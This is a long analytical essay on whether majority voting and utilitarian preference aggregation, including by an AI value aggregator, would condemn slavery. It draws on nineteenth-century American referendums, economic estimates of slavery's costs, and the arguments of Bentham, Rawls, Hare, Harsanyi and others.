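The formula needs a value for *a*, and a few American elections come close to measuring it. In 1824 Illinois voted on whether to call a convention to change its constitution. Slavery was technically illegal there but survived through lifetime indentures, and the Madison County Historical Society's *Governor Edward Coles* explains that the convention's supporters wanted to legalise it fully. They lost, with 57 percent voting against. The Baptist History Homepage gives a total of 11,612 votes and a majority of 1,668, or 6,640 to 4,972. Turnout was more than double that of the presidential election later that year. The official totals omit about 100 votes from the settlement of Atlas, nearly all of them against the convention according to RootsWeb, but adding them barely changes the percentage.

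Only white men could vote. Illinois had 917 enslaved people in 1820, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860*. Giving all of them the vote would probably have enlarged the majority against the convention, but the convention was defeated without their votes.

Oregon's white men voted in November 1857 on a proposed state constitution. Election judges asked each voter aloud, "Do you vote for slavery in Oregon?", and then a similar question about free Black people. 50 Constitutions reproduces the questions and the instruction to write each voter's answers beside his name in the poll book. According to the University of Oregon, 75 percent voted against slavery and 89 percent voted to keep free Black people out.

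If the same men answered both questions, at least 64 percent of them voted against slavery and for exclusion. The exclusion clause barred Black people who did not already live in Oregon from moving there, owning land, making contracts or suing in court. It stayed in the constitution until 1926. Many of these voters evidently objected to slavery because it would bring Black people to Oregon. A value aggregator that recorded only their votes on slavery would produce a badly distorted account of their values.

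Kansas produced two landslides in opposite directions within eight months. Proslavery delegates had written the Lecompton constitution, which placed the right to own slaves "before and higher than any constitutional sanction" (quoted in Jefferson Jayhawkers' *Constitution Writing*). On 21 December 1857 voters approved its slavery article by 6,266 to 567. Freehling's *The Road to Disunion* (2007) explains that Northern settlers stayed away because they did not expect a fair count. They did vote on 2 August 1858, when the territory rejected the whole constitution by 11,300 to 1,788, according to KSGenWeb's *English Bill*. *The Triumph of Douglas* puts the votes in favour at 1,926. As measures of *a*, the December vote gives 8 percent and the August vote about 86 percent.

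The August figure is much better because both sides took part, but slavery was not the only thing at stake. Under the English bill, the act of Congress that set up the vote, Kansas would have to wait for statehood until it had about 93,000 people if voters rejected the constitution, according to a newspaper report in the Walt Whitman Archive. Some voters may have put up with the constitution to get statehood sooner, while others may have rejected it because of how its supporters had behaved. Again, only white men could vote.

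All three electorates came out well above the 43 percent that abolition needed nationally, but their results don't belong in the formula. These men were deciding whether to let slavery into places that had very little of it (Freehling puts the number of enslaved people in Kansas at 200), and most of them lost nothing by voting no. Their votes don't show how many people would have abolished slavery where it was established, as in Georgia. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with about 40 percent of the popular vote, on a platform that opposed the spread of slavery but promised to leave it alone in the states that had it. Even if every Lincoln voter had wanted abolition, and most did not, that would have been slightly too few. Lincoln's share is a crude measure of support for abolition, because women had no vote and in most of the South nobody could get a Lincoln ballot. Still, a national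 majority vote in 1860 that included the enslaved would probably have kept slavery.

### Douglas and Lincoln

Kansas held these votes because of Stephen Douglas, the Illinois senator behind the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854. The act repealed the Missouri Compromise, which had kept slavery out of much of the West, and let settlers decide whether to allow it. Douglas called this popular sovereignty. Teaching American History's *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise* summarises his view that the people in a territory had a right to vote for slavery or freedom, whether or not Congress agreed. An AI required to carry out the wishes of any solid majority would apply much the same principle.

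Lincoln answered Douglas at Peoria, Illinois, in October 1854. He accepted self-government but denied that popular sovereignty was an example of it. In *Speech at Peoria*, he said that when a white man governs himself, that is self-government, but when he also governs another man, it is despotism. For Lincoln, whether Douglas's principle applied depended on whether a Black man was a man. If he was, he had as much right to govern himself as the settlers did, and they could not vote that right away.

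Lincoln made two demands, and the vote in the community of 100 meets only one of them. The first was to "allow all the governed an equal voice in the government", as quoted on the site WIST. This is a demand for standing, and the vote of 87 to 13 meets it, at least on the day of the vote, but slavery still wins. The second was that no man is good enough to govern another "without that other's consent". The vote fails this demand because the 13 have not consented. Only the second demand protects a minority that loses, but meeting it takes much more than a share in majority rule. Lincoln did not press the first demand very far, since in the same speech he denied that he was arguing for political equality between Black and white people.

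Giving the 200 enslaved people in Kansas the vote would have made little difference. Most of the people a vote for slavery would have harmed were still in Missouri or Virginia, or not yet born, and their owners would have brought them to Kansas only after slavery had won. Douglas had limited the electorate to settlers, which excluded nearly everyone with the most to lose.

### South Carolina gets the vote

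South Carolina, where enslaved people had been a majority, eventually held a vote that included formerly enslaved men. The Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery in 1865, but that year a legislature chosen by white men passed a Black Code, which required Black people to buy a licence for any work other than farming or domestic service. In March 1867 Congress ordered the defeated Southern states to write new constitutions and let Black men vote for the delegates. About 80,000 Black men and 47,000 white men registered in South Carolina.

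In November they voted on whether to hold a convention, with nearly 69,000 in favour and about 2,300 against. The proposal would fail unless half of all registered voters took part, so most white voters stayed at home, but enough Black men voted to reach that number without them. The convention met in Charleston in January 1868, and most of its delegates were Black. It wrote a constitution that permanently barred slavery from the state, gave the vote to men of every race and opened the public schools to all children. Voters ratified it that April by roughly 70,000 to 27,000. That is about as close as American history comes to a vote on slavery by people who had lived under it, although women, who made up half of the formerly enslaved, still could not vote.

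The Black majority then lost its political power. White paramilitary groups used violence and fraud to take back the state government in 1876, and in 1895 a new constitutional convention wrote literacy and property tests that kept most Black men from voting. Black people were about 60 percent of the state's population at the time, but only six of the convention's roughly 160 delegates were Black. One of the six, Robert Smalls, was born into slavery in Beaufort and had also been a delegate in 1868.

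## Adding up gains and losses: what the sum says about slavery

Under a utilitarian sum, unlike a majority vote, the interests of the 13 enslaved people can outweigh those of the 87 free people. In this community of 100, slavery lowers the total once each enslaved person loses more than about 6.7 times what each free person gains. This threshold changes with the ratio of free to enslaved people.

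Let *p* again be the enslaved share of the population, and suppose that slavery costs each enslaved person *L* units and gives each free person *G*. Averaged over the whole population, slavery then does *pL* units of harm and (1 − *p*)*G* units of good per head. The total goes against slavery when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

Dividing both sides by *pG* gives

*L* / *G* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The right-hand side is the number of free people per enslaved person. The United States in 1860 had about 27.5 million free people and 3.95 million enslaved, so slavery fails if an enslaved person lost more than about 7 times what a free person gained.

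| Population | Enslaved share | Loss needed, as a multiple of each free person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, early 1830s | about 84% | 0.2 |
| South Carolina, 1860 | 57% | 0.75 |
| All slave states, 1860 | 32% | 2.1 |
| United States, 1860 | 12.6% | 7 |
| Jamaica and Great Britain together, early 1830s | about 2% | about 50 |
| Delaware, 1860 | 1.6% | 61 |

The threshold rises steeply as the enslaved minority shrinks. Delaware had about 1,800 enslaved people, and for the sum to condemn slavery there, each would have had to lose 61 times what each free Delawarean gained. They may well have lost that much if the free gained very little. In a vote, those 1,800 people would have had almost no effect on the result.

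The sum also ignores people with nothing at stake, whereas Britons would have decided a joint vote with Jamaica even if slavery made no difference to them. The threshold of about 50 applies only if every Briton gained as much from slavery as every free Jamaican did, which is absurd. The thresholds for the United States depend on the same assumption, which is doubtful there too.

### Counting only the families that owned people

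The 1860 census recorded just under 400,000 slaveholders. Free American families averaged a little over five people, so roughly 2.1 million people, about one free person in 13, lived in slaveholding families. If nobody else gained from slavery, the threshold for the whole country drops from 7 to about 0.53, which is 2.1 million beneficiaries divided by 3.95 million enslaved people. There would be fewer beneficiaries than victims even if slaveholding families had averaged nine members.

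Narrowing the group of beneficiaries also raises the gain per beneficiary, so it changes the verdict only if the total gain shrinks. In the community of 100, about 7 of the 87 free people would belong to slaveholding families. If each of the 7 gains a little over 12 units and the other 80 gain nothing, the total gain is still 87.

There were nearly two enslaved people for every member of a slaveholding family. The gains from slavery therefore exceed the losses only if keeping two people enslaved was worth more to that family member than freedom was worth to the two of them combined, which is hard to believe.

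### Bentham's version

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, made a similar argument in *Principles of the Civil Code*. He wrote that if each master had only one slave, the good and the evil might be nearly equal. But once a country establishes slavery, it becomes "the lot of the greatest number", and masters own slaves by the hundred or the thousand. Bentham thought it was easy to tell what each side wanted. Masters evidently liked slavery, since they could have ended it whenever they chose, and slaves evidently disliked it, since only force kept them in it. He allowed that people used to slavery might feel the difference from freedom less than outsiders supposed, but he thought it absurd to prove by calculation that a miserable man ought to be happy.

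Bentham's headcount fits Jamaica, but it fits the United States only if slaveholding families are the only beneficiaries counted. His remark about one slave to one master is also an awkward concession for an opponent of slavery. It makes his first argument depend on the ratio of slaves to masters, so the argument would be much weaker against slavery in a country of small slaveholders.

Bentham also argued that a free man produces more than a slave. A slave hides what he can do, he reasoned, because working well only shows his master how much more to demand. If all the slaves were freed, their extra output would exceed what the masters lost. Britain's emancipation act of 1833 tested this. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Three Philosophers on Slavery*, a teaching handout, free labour after seven years was yielding a much smaller surplus than slave labour had. Plantations went bankrupt, and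 many people argued for a return to slavery. The philosopher John Stuart Mill replied with what he called a "gospel of leisure", asking how many luxuries were worth the labour they required. Mill's reply is much the better utilitarian argument. If freed people chose to rest when they could have been cutting cane, the rest was worth more to them than the wages, and measuring only sugar output omits that gain.

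Bentham wanted emancipation to be gradual and, where possible, to the master's advantage. He suggested, for example, freeing a tenth of an estate's slaves, drawn by lot, whenever it passed to an heir. On its own, and ignoring births, this would leave more than half of them enslaved after six inheritances. Critics accused him of giving too much weight to the security of owners' property, and Rosen (2005) quotes one who blamed his denial of natural rights. Rosen disagrees. According to Skelton's review of *Utilitarianism and Empire*, the book containing Rosen's essay, Rosen holds that Bentham favoured delay to protect the enslaved, who needed some means of support before they were freed. Rosen also points to a 1789 letter in which Bentham wanted the slave trade to end without compensation for the traders.

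Rosen may be right about what worried Bentham most, but in the *Civil Code* chapter Bentham plainly weighs the masters' fortunes as well. Anyone who includes slaveholders' losses in the sum has to weigh them when deciding how to end slavery, even after deciding to end it. Delaying abolition to spare the owners then keeps people enslaved for longer.

### Putting a price on enslavement

Bentham had no figures for *L* or *G*. Hornbeck and Logan try to supply some for the United States in 1860. They compare what an enslaved person's labour cost the enslaver with what slavery cost the enslaved person, and treat the difference as waste. Similarly, the owner of a factory that poisons a river ignores the harm to people downstream.

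Hornbeck and Logan put the enslaver's cost at $60 a year for each enslaved person. About $30 of that went on food, housing and other upkeep. The other $30 is the purchase price expressed as a yearly amount, and represents what owning the person was worth. The figures are low because they are averages that include children and old people as well as field hands. Hornbeck and Logan assume that owners used enslaved labour up to the point where it produced no more than it cost them, so they also value each person's yearly output at $60.

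They estimate the cost to the enslaved in three ways, each starting from $40, the yearly labour income per person on free Southern farms.

The lowest estimate comes from the period after the war, when landowners tried to hire freed people back into gangs, the closely driven work groups of the plantations. Most freed people refused, even at roughly two and a half times the ordinary rate, or $100 instead of $40. Because most refused, $100 is a low figure even for the work, and it includes nothing for whippings or the sale of children.

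A second estimate adds the hours outside work, which enslaved people did not control either. Hornbeck and Logan value those hours at twice the free income, or $80, which brings the total to $180.

The highest estimate uses the *value of statistical life*, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose a worker will accept an extra 1 percent chance of dying this year for an extra one and a half years' pay. At that rate, certain death corresponds to 150 years' pay. At $40 a year, that is $6,000, which is worth $420 a year at 7 percent interest. Hornbeck and Logan use the value of a life as a stand-in for the value of freedom because so many enslaved people spoke of risking death to escape.

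Subtracting the $60 and multiplying by four million people gives the yearly gain from emancipation, which they compare with a gross domestic product (GDP) of $4.17 billion:

| Method | Yearly cost to each enslaved person | Total gain from emancipation | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for gang labour | $100 | $160 million | 4% |
| Adding the rest of their time | $180 | $480 million | 12% |
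| Value of statistical life | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |

These figures can be put into the threshold formula, though Hornbeck and Logan do not use them that way. On the lowest estimate, an enslaved person bore $100 of costs and received $30 of upkeep, for a net loss of $70. Enslavers gained $30 per enslaved person, or about $4.40 per free person. The loss per enslaved person is 16 times the gain per free person, more than double the threshold of 7. On the highest estimate, it is nearly 90 times.

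The method does not guarantee this result. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that if enslaved people had been worth $5,600 each to their owners, rather than the $430 that $30 a year implies, enslavers would have gained as much as the enslaved lost. They add that slavery would still have been wrong.

The highest estimate is the most speculative, because people may not value a lifetime of slavery at nearly a hundred times as much as a 1 percent risk. Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that it could be too high or too low. It also rests on the troubling assumption that poor people's lives have a low value because they can't demand much money for risking them. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that the $420 figure treats an enslaved person's life as worth three-tenths of the average American's. If they start instead from the national average income of $130 a head, the same steps give a yearly cost of $1,365,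 and the gain from emancipation exceeds GDP.

Hornbeck and Logan measure economic surplus rather than total welfare. Surplus is the dollar value of what people produced minus everything it cost to produce, and they decline to weigh the well-being of enslavers against that of the enslaved. Treating their totals as a utilitarian sum assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is the kind of interpersonal comparison they avoid. That assumption probably favours slavery, since a dollar must have mattered more to someone living on $30 a year than to the person who owned him.

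### If four million people could move

Hornbeck and Logan hold the rest of the economy fixed when people leave slavery. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, let it adjust. They assembled census records on free and enslaved workers in every county in 1860, and built a model in which free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work. Slaveholders make those choices for enslaved workers to maximise profit. The model assumes that without slavery, enslaved workers would have behaved exactly as free workers did. Removing slavery from the model changes wages and prices everywhere, and free people move in response.

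To learn how much of the value of enslaved people's work went to their owners, Allen and colleagues used the pay records of US Army forts, which hired free workers and also hired enslaved workers from their owners for the same jobs. The forts paid 18 percent less for an enslaved worker, apparently because they also covered his living costs. The researchers infer that the owner took the other 82 percent.

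They then remove slavery's restrictions one at a time. Letting enslaved workers decide how hard to work is worth as much to them as a 361 percent rise in pay. Letting them keep their earnings adds a further 81 percent, and letting them choose their job and county adds another 55 percent. The gains compound, so the total is 4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55, or nearly 13 times the original pay. To get an enslaved worker's free consent to the same life, an owner would have had to pay 1,192 percent more. Forced effort accounts for most of that increase, with stolen wages a distant second.

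Allen and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the model covers only work, pay and place. Violence, abuse and the humiliation of being property affected enslaved people in every county and every job, so comparing counties or jobs cannot show how much these harms mattered.

Emancipation also ends slaveholders' profits and leaves free workers 0.7 percent worse off, because freed people move to the better jobs and places and push wages down there. So slavery did benefit some people outside slaveholding families, though not by much. The 0.7 percent loss and the 1,192 percent gain are percentages of different incomes, but Hornbeck and Logan's dollar figures allow a rough conversion. If the enslaved workers' pay was their $30 of upkeep, a gain of 1,192 percent is about $358 a year. A loss of 0.7 percent on an income of $130 is 91 cents. For the whole country, the gains total about $1.4 billion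 and the losses about $145 million, of which $120 million is lost profit. Even if $30 is three times too high, the gains from emancipation are more than three times the losses.

The two studies disagree about how emancipation affects output. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that output falls from $60 to $40 for each person freed, because people stop working at the pace of gang labor. Allen and colleagues find that GDP rises by 9.1 percent, because freed people move north and into manufacturing and services, where they produce more. In the decades after the war, far fewer Black Southerners left than the model predicts, and Allen and colleagues suggest that family ties, Black Codes and racial violence held them back. Their figure of 1,192 percent therefore describes a more complete emancipation than the one the United States carried out. Slavery fails the utilitarian sum whether emancipation raises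 or lowers output.

### Six dollars a year

Both studies count money and the burdens of the enslaved, but the utilitarian sum also has to include feelings free people had about slavery that were unrelated to profit. For example, a white farmer who owned nobody might have enjoyed ranking above every Black person in the county, or dreaded what would happen if slavery ended.

Neither study calculates how strong those feelings would have to be to reverse the result, but Hornbeck and Logan's totals imply an answer. Dividing the gain from emancipation by the 27.5 million free people gives how much each of them, on average, would have to value slavery beyond any profit for the two sides to balance. This is about $6 a year on the lowest estimate of the gain, $160 million, $17 on the middle estimate and $52 on the highest. Average income was $130 a year, so $6 was a little over two weeks' income and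 $52 was nearly five months'.

It is hard to believe that free Americans, including Northerners and free Black people, would on average have given up five months' income a year to keep other people in slavery. Two weeks' income is more believable. If only the 8.4 million or so free people of the slave states cared, they would have had to value slavery at about $19 each on the lowest estimate and about $170 on the highest. $170 is more than the average person's entire income, but $19 is well within what people pay for things they care about.

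There is some evidence that people felt the opposite way. Allen and colleagues cite work by Hoyt Bleakley and Paul Rhode on the border between the free and slave states. Land on the slave side was cheaper, free workers earned more there, and fewer free white people lived there, which suggests that they had to be paid extra to live among slavery. However, someone can dislike living near slavery and still fear abolition. Oregon's voters rejected slavery but voted by an even larger margin to keep free Black people out. An Ohio farmer who would never have moved to Kentucky might have paid something to keep Kentucky's slaves from moving to Ohio. The sum also includes people who hated slavery, and each one willing to pay $6 a year to end it cancels out one person willing to pay $6 a year to keep it.

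A national average of $6 in favour of slavery therefore seems too high, but it can't be ruled out. The verdict against slavery is robust on the highest estimate and fragile on the lowest. Since the lowest leaves out most of what was terrible about slavery, the robust verdict is much more likely to be correct. Even so, it is disturbing that the spread of contempt for Black people could have reversed the result. If it had led the average free person to value slavery at $10 a year instead of nothing, the sum would have come out in favour of slavery on the lowest estimate, even though no enslaved person's life had become any easier.

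### Rawls's objection

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that the case against slavery should not depend on such a calculation. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he noted that a utilitarian can call slavery unjust on the grounds that the slaveholder's advantages do not outweigh the harm to the slave and to society. Rawls agreed that slavery is unjust but rejected this reason for it.

Rawls's own reason starts from people who have no authority over one another and must settle the rules they will live by. Each must commit to the rules before knowing what position he will end up in. A practice is just if it follows principles that everyone could accept on those terms. Rawls argued that nobody could accept slavery this way, because the slaveholder makes a claim on the slave that he would refuse to honour if someone made it on him. The slaveholder's gains therefore have "no weight at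 all", so there is no need to ask whether they outweigh anything.

Rawls anticipated the utilitarian's answer that ordinary ideas of justice are rules of thumb. On this view, slavery nearly always does more harm than good, so it is useful for people to believe that it is always wrong. It would be right in the rare case where it did more good than harm, so the belief would be mistaken, though useful. Rawls replied that this misdescribes how people excuse slavery. They might say that a government that has inherited slavery needs to take it apart piece by piece, or that slavery is conceivably an improvement on whatever came before it. They don't argue that the masters gained enough to make up for what the slaves lost. Rawls thought that anyone who did argue this would be making a mistake in moral reasoning, whatever the size of the gains and losses.

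The six dollars show why this objection has force. If an enslaved man complains that he has been wronged, nobody answers him by reporting that his neighbours enjoy his position slightly more than expected. In the utilitarian sum, that extra enjoyment counts against his complaint and, with enough neighbours, outweighs it.

Rawls claims too much when he says that the slaveholder, by his own admission, has no right to what he gains, because some slaveholders would have denied it. The Roman freedmen who bought slaves do not refute him, since they had wanted slavery for other people but not for themselves, which is the inconsistency he describes. A warrior in a society that enslaves its captives is a harder case if he sincerely accepts that he would be enslaved if he lost a battle. Rawls would have to reply that this man learned to accept the principle in a society that already had slaves, and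 would not have chosen it from a position of equality. That may well be true, but then the argument depends on what people would agree to under fair conditions, not on what actual slaveholders admit.

Rawls shows that adding up gains and losses gives the wrong kind of reason for condemning slavery. He does not show that the sum has ever come out in favour of slavery, so someone who cares only about reaching the right verdict could accept his argument and keep using the sum.

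### Hare's two islands

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, took roughly that position in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979). In *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), the philosopher Stephen Clark recounts Hare's example of two neighbouring islands. On Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel or unusual punishments. The people of Camaica are free, but so poor that some of them regularly try to become slaves on Juba. Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery in these circumstances, but he thought them very unlikely. Given human nature, masters would hardly go on treating slaves humanely, and owning people would gradually corrupt the masters. For Hare, slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery, not because it violates a fundamental right.

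Hare is consistent, and he is right that an invented island is poor evidence about real plantations. A utilitarian can condemn every slave society in history without believing in rights. But Juba is a convenient example for him. Its slaves are better off than their free neighbours, so *L* is negative in the threshold formula and there is no loss to outweigh. Bentham's test, that no free person is willing to become a slave, would not count against slavery there either.

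Utilitarians should worry about cases where slavery does terrible harm to a few people, but slight benefits to many others add up to more than that harm. The United States of 1860 may have been within a few dollars per person of being such a case, if the lowest estimate of the harm, $100 a year, is anywhere near correct. Hare could fairly reply that this estimate is far too low, but then his condemnation of American slavery, unlike Rawls's, would depend on someone establishing the right figure.

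### Who does the sum

Clark agreed with Hare that Juba would get worse, and gave the history of domestic animals as evidence. People once kept animals on a variety of terms, treating some almost as friends, but came to treat them all as material. But he thought this counted against Hare's method as well as against slavery, because the masters on Juba do the calculating and will discount the slaves' preferences without noticing. For a while they may allow for food, clothing and shelter, which everyone needs. They are unlikely to allow for one slave's wish to hear Beethoven quartets or another's wish for a different job. When times are hard, the masters will remind the slaves of the common good, as defined by the masters.

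Clark therefore argued that even a utilitarian does better to act as if people had a right to run their own lives, since that belief protects them from other people's biased calculations of gains and losses. An enlightened ruler who set out to teach this belief would be acting against it, because she would be deciding everyone's future for them. Clark thought no such ruler was needed, because evolution had already given people a capacity to respect one another. He took the right of self-determination to express that respect, and held that slavery is wrong because it violates that right.

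The argument about bias is strong, and history supports it, since slaveholders did declare that their slaves were contented. It shows that masters should not do the sum, and that a society is safer with a firm rule against slavery than with a willingness to redo the sum. It leaves open whether an unbiased sum could be trusted, and Clark himself allowed that an objective utilitarian might reach the right answer. His appeal to evolution is much weaker. Slaveholders had evolved the same capacity for respect, and it did not stop them. If people have evolved to respect one another, they have presumably evolved to dominate one another too, and the theory of evolution gives them no reason to follow one impulse over the other.

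A value aggregator could repeat the discounting Clark described without sharing a slaveholder's prejudices. Hornbeck and Logan set out to count losses to enslaved people that earlier economists had ignored. Their main estimate still values an enslaved person's life at three-tenths of the average American's, because it starts from what people on poor Southern farms earned.

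## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

In the community of 100, a utilitarian would condemn slavery if each enslaved person loses ten units of utility and each free person gains one. That result depends on a unit being the same size for everyone, but people's preferences alone don't determine how one person's unit compares with another's.

Economists measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another by looking at which gambles she would accept. Suppose an enslaved woman most wants to be free and near her children, would settle for being free but far from them, and least wants to stay enslaved. She is offered a choice between freedom far from her children and a gamble that gives her either the best outcome or the worst. If she finds the two options equally good when the gamble has a 60 percent chance of the best outcome, then freedom far from her children scores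 60 on a scale where staying enslaved is 0 and freedom near them is 100.

Economists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They can use them to compare the gaps between outcomes for one person, but not to compare her gaps with anyone else's. Scores of 0, 600 and 1,000 describe this woman's choices just as well as 0, 60 and 100, but they give her ten times the influence when everyone's scores are added up.

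### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved a theorem that seems to make the case for adding. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, state it informally. It assumes that each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to yield utilities, and that society's preferences are too. It also assumes that society prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Society's ranking must then match a weighted sum of people's utilities:

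*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

The theorem does not fix the weights, *w*. The last assumption rules out a weight of zero for enslaved people, since their wish for freedom must prevail if everyone else is indifferent, but a weight of one-thousandth would satisfy it. If each enslaved person loses ten units, the sum opposes slavery only when an enslaved person's weight is more than about two-thirds of a free person's. At three-fifths, the weighted losses total 78 and the sum favors slavery.

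Harsanyi argued for equal weights. A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, quotes him reasoning that someone who judges impartially should choose as if he had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. In the community of 100, that means a 13 percent chance of being enslaved and an 87 percent chance of being free. Someone choosing this way would accept slavery only if he thought the harm of being enslaved was less than 6.7 times the benefit of being free among slaves. The argument sets the probability of each position, but the person choosing still has to judge how bad slavery is.

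### Imagining being someone else

An *extended preference* is a preference for being one person in one situation over being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that the idea is coherent. Someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even with no prospect of becoming either. If everyone had the same extended preferences, these would provide the common scale that ordinary preferences lack.

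Harsanyi thought everyone had the same underlying preferences about which life to have. When two people disagree, something in their upbringing or biology caused the disagreement, so he proposed including those causes in the description of each life and expected the disagreement to disappear. The philosopher John Broome answers that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for. In an example that Greaves and Lederman take from him, Olga values scholarship and Neil values money. Even with upbringing included, Olga would rather be a scholar with a scholar's upbringing than a banker with a banker's upbringing, and Neil would prefer the reverse.

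Broome is right, and the disagreement could allow slavery to continue. Suppose the 87 free people imagine being enslaved and put the loss at five units, while the 13 enslaved people put it at ten. The average of all 100 estimates is 5.65, below the 6.7 needed to end slavery. This happens even though the procedure counts enslaved people's preferences and weights every estimate equally, because most of the estimates come from people who have never been enslaved.

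Greaves and Lederman's main objection is that extended preferences can contradict the idea they are meant to rescue, that a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer outcome *w* to outcome *z* for themselves, but everyone, including them, would rather be Olga in *z* than Neil in *w*, and would rather be Neil in *z* than Olga in *w*. Respecting all these preferences means ranking Olga in *w* above Olga in *z*, Olga in *z* above Neil in *w*, Neil in *w* above Neil in *z*, and Neil in *z* above Olga in *w*. This ranking is circular, so no scale can represent it.

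The circle can arise only if someone who imagines being Neil ranks Neil's options differently from Neil. Olga may think so little of bankers' tastes that she would want them to go unsatisfied if she had them. A planter could likewise prefer that, if he were an enslaved man longing for freedom, someone would keep him at work for his own good.

A defender of extended preferences could reply that rational, fully informed people would respect the facts about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman think this reply leads to one of two bad results. If such people may still disagree, one person can block a comparison, so hardly any two lives are comparable. If they may not disagree, the account is circular, because a life is better when rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only when they prefer the better life.

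Their other paper proves a theorem that leads to a similar problem. If a rule for combining extended preferences meets several mild-looking conditions, every individual can veto every comparison. A single planter who insisted that slaves were better off than free labourers would prevent the rule from ranking free labourers as better off. Greaves and Lederman suggest avoiding this by dropping the condition that a comparison of two lives should depend only on how people rank those two. They would look for something like the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with everyone's rankings taken together. But when there are only two lives to compare, the Kemeny–Young rule gives the majority's ranking.

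These comparisons may still be possible. Greaves and Lederman take it as obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and conclude that a theory unable to explain this is false. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by Ng, also defends comparing people, using as its unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This unit might work for pleasures and pains, but it would give more weight to people who notice finer differences, and that would need to be justified.

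### Rescaling everyone to the same range

A designer could avoid judging whose loss is larger by *normalising* preferences, or rescaling each person's preferences to a common range or spread before adding them. The best-known version gives each person's favourite option a score of 1 and their least favourite 0. Another gives everyone's scores the same variance. Both look fair because nobody gets a longer scale than anyone else.

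With only two options, normalisation throws away all the information about intensity. Take slavery and abolition. A person's preferences, even over gambles between them, can only take three forms: preferring slavery, preferring abolition, or being indifferent. So a normalisation that looks only at preferences must treat a man who would die for his freedom exactly like one who mildly favours abolition. If it also treats the two options alike, it must put the same gap, *g*, between them for everyone who isn't indifferent. In the community of 100, the total for slavery minus the total for abolition is then

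87*g* − 13*g* = 74*g*

Slavery wins for any positive *g*, as it did by head count. This includes the 0-to-1 scale, where *g* is 1, and the requirement that every person's scores have a variance of 1, which makes *g* 2.

Differences in intensity show up again when there is a third option to compare with the other two. Suppose someone outside the community offers to compensate the owners for abolition, as Parliament did in Jamaica. The free people score this 0.9, nearly as high as keeping slavery. We assume for simplicity that the enslaved care only about being free.

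| Option | Each free person | Each enslaved person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery continues | 1 | 0 | 87 |
| Freedom with compensation | 0.9 | 1 | 91.3 |
| Freedom without compensation | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Freedom with compensation wins, although 87 people would vote for slavery over it. In a move from slavery to freedom with compensation, each free person loses 0.1 and each enslaved person gains 1. The gain is ten times the loss, which is above the threshold of 6.7.

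But this result is easy to reverse. If nobody proposes freedom without compensation, only two options remain and slavery wins again by 87 to 13. The enslaved therefore need someone to propose an option that finishes last. Owners can also reverse the result by adding a threat, such as selling everyone to a harsher plantation, which makes the enslaved people's wish to be free count for less. If the enslaved score the sale at 0 and their present condition at 0.5, slavery's total rises to 93.5, which beats compensated freedom's 91.3.

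Greaves and Lederman mention a possible answer, which is to score people over every conceivable option, so that nobody can manipulate the set of options. They doubt that "every conceivable option" has clear enough boundaries. With so many options, the gap between slavery and freedom may also shrink to a small fraction of most people's scales, so a fanatic who cares about almost nothing else could outweigh many of them. There are also many ways to normalise, and no obvious reason to choose one over the others.

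Lying is a more immediate problem. Casella and Sanchez (2017) note in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that the 0-to-1 scale satisfies an attractive set of axioms but is vulnerable to misreporting. In the table, a free person whose honest score for compensated freedom is 0.9 can claim to find it as bad as uncompensated freedom and score it 0. If five of the 87 do this, compensated freedom's total falls to 86.8 and slavery wins by 0.2 points. The enslaved cannot offset this by exaggerating, because their honest scores are already at the ends of the scale.

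### Asking what people would pay

Money is another common scale. An aggregator could ask how much each person would pay to keep or end slavery, and compare the totals. This seems to discourage lying, since people who exaggerate may have to pay.

If each of the 87 free people would pay a dollar to keep slavery, the 13 enslaved people have to offer at least $6.70 each to outbid them. An enslaved person could legally own little or nothing, since the law generally treated even small savings as the owner's. If each of the 13 has saved $5 and offers all of it, slavery wins by $87 to $65. If they have nothing, it wins by $87 to $0, the same result as if their preferences weren't counted. Because slavery took their earnings, even a strong desire for freedom registers as weak or absent when preferences are measured in money.

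Like the dollar totals for 1860, the money scale assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Greaves and Lederman call that assumption highly implausible and complain that economists who claim to avoid comparing people make it without saying so. The aggregator could instead ask how much an enslaved person would have to receive to agree to remain enslaved. The amount would be far larger and might have no limit, but the question assumes that the enslaved person already has a right to freedom, which slaveholders denied.

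### Equal budgets of votes

Another way to limit exaggeration is to give everyone the same number of votes to divide among many issues, so that someone who puts extra votes on one issue has fewer for the rest. The economist Alessandra Casella developed a scheme of this kind called *storable votes*, in which people can save votes on matters they care little about and use them where they care more. Casella argues in *Storable Votes* that a minority then wins only when it cares strongly and the majority does not.

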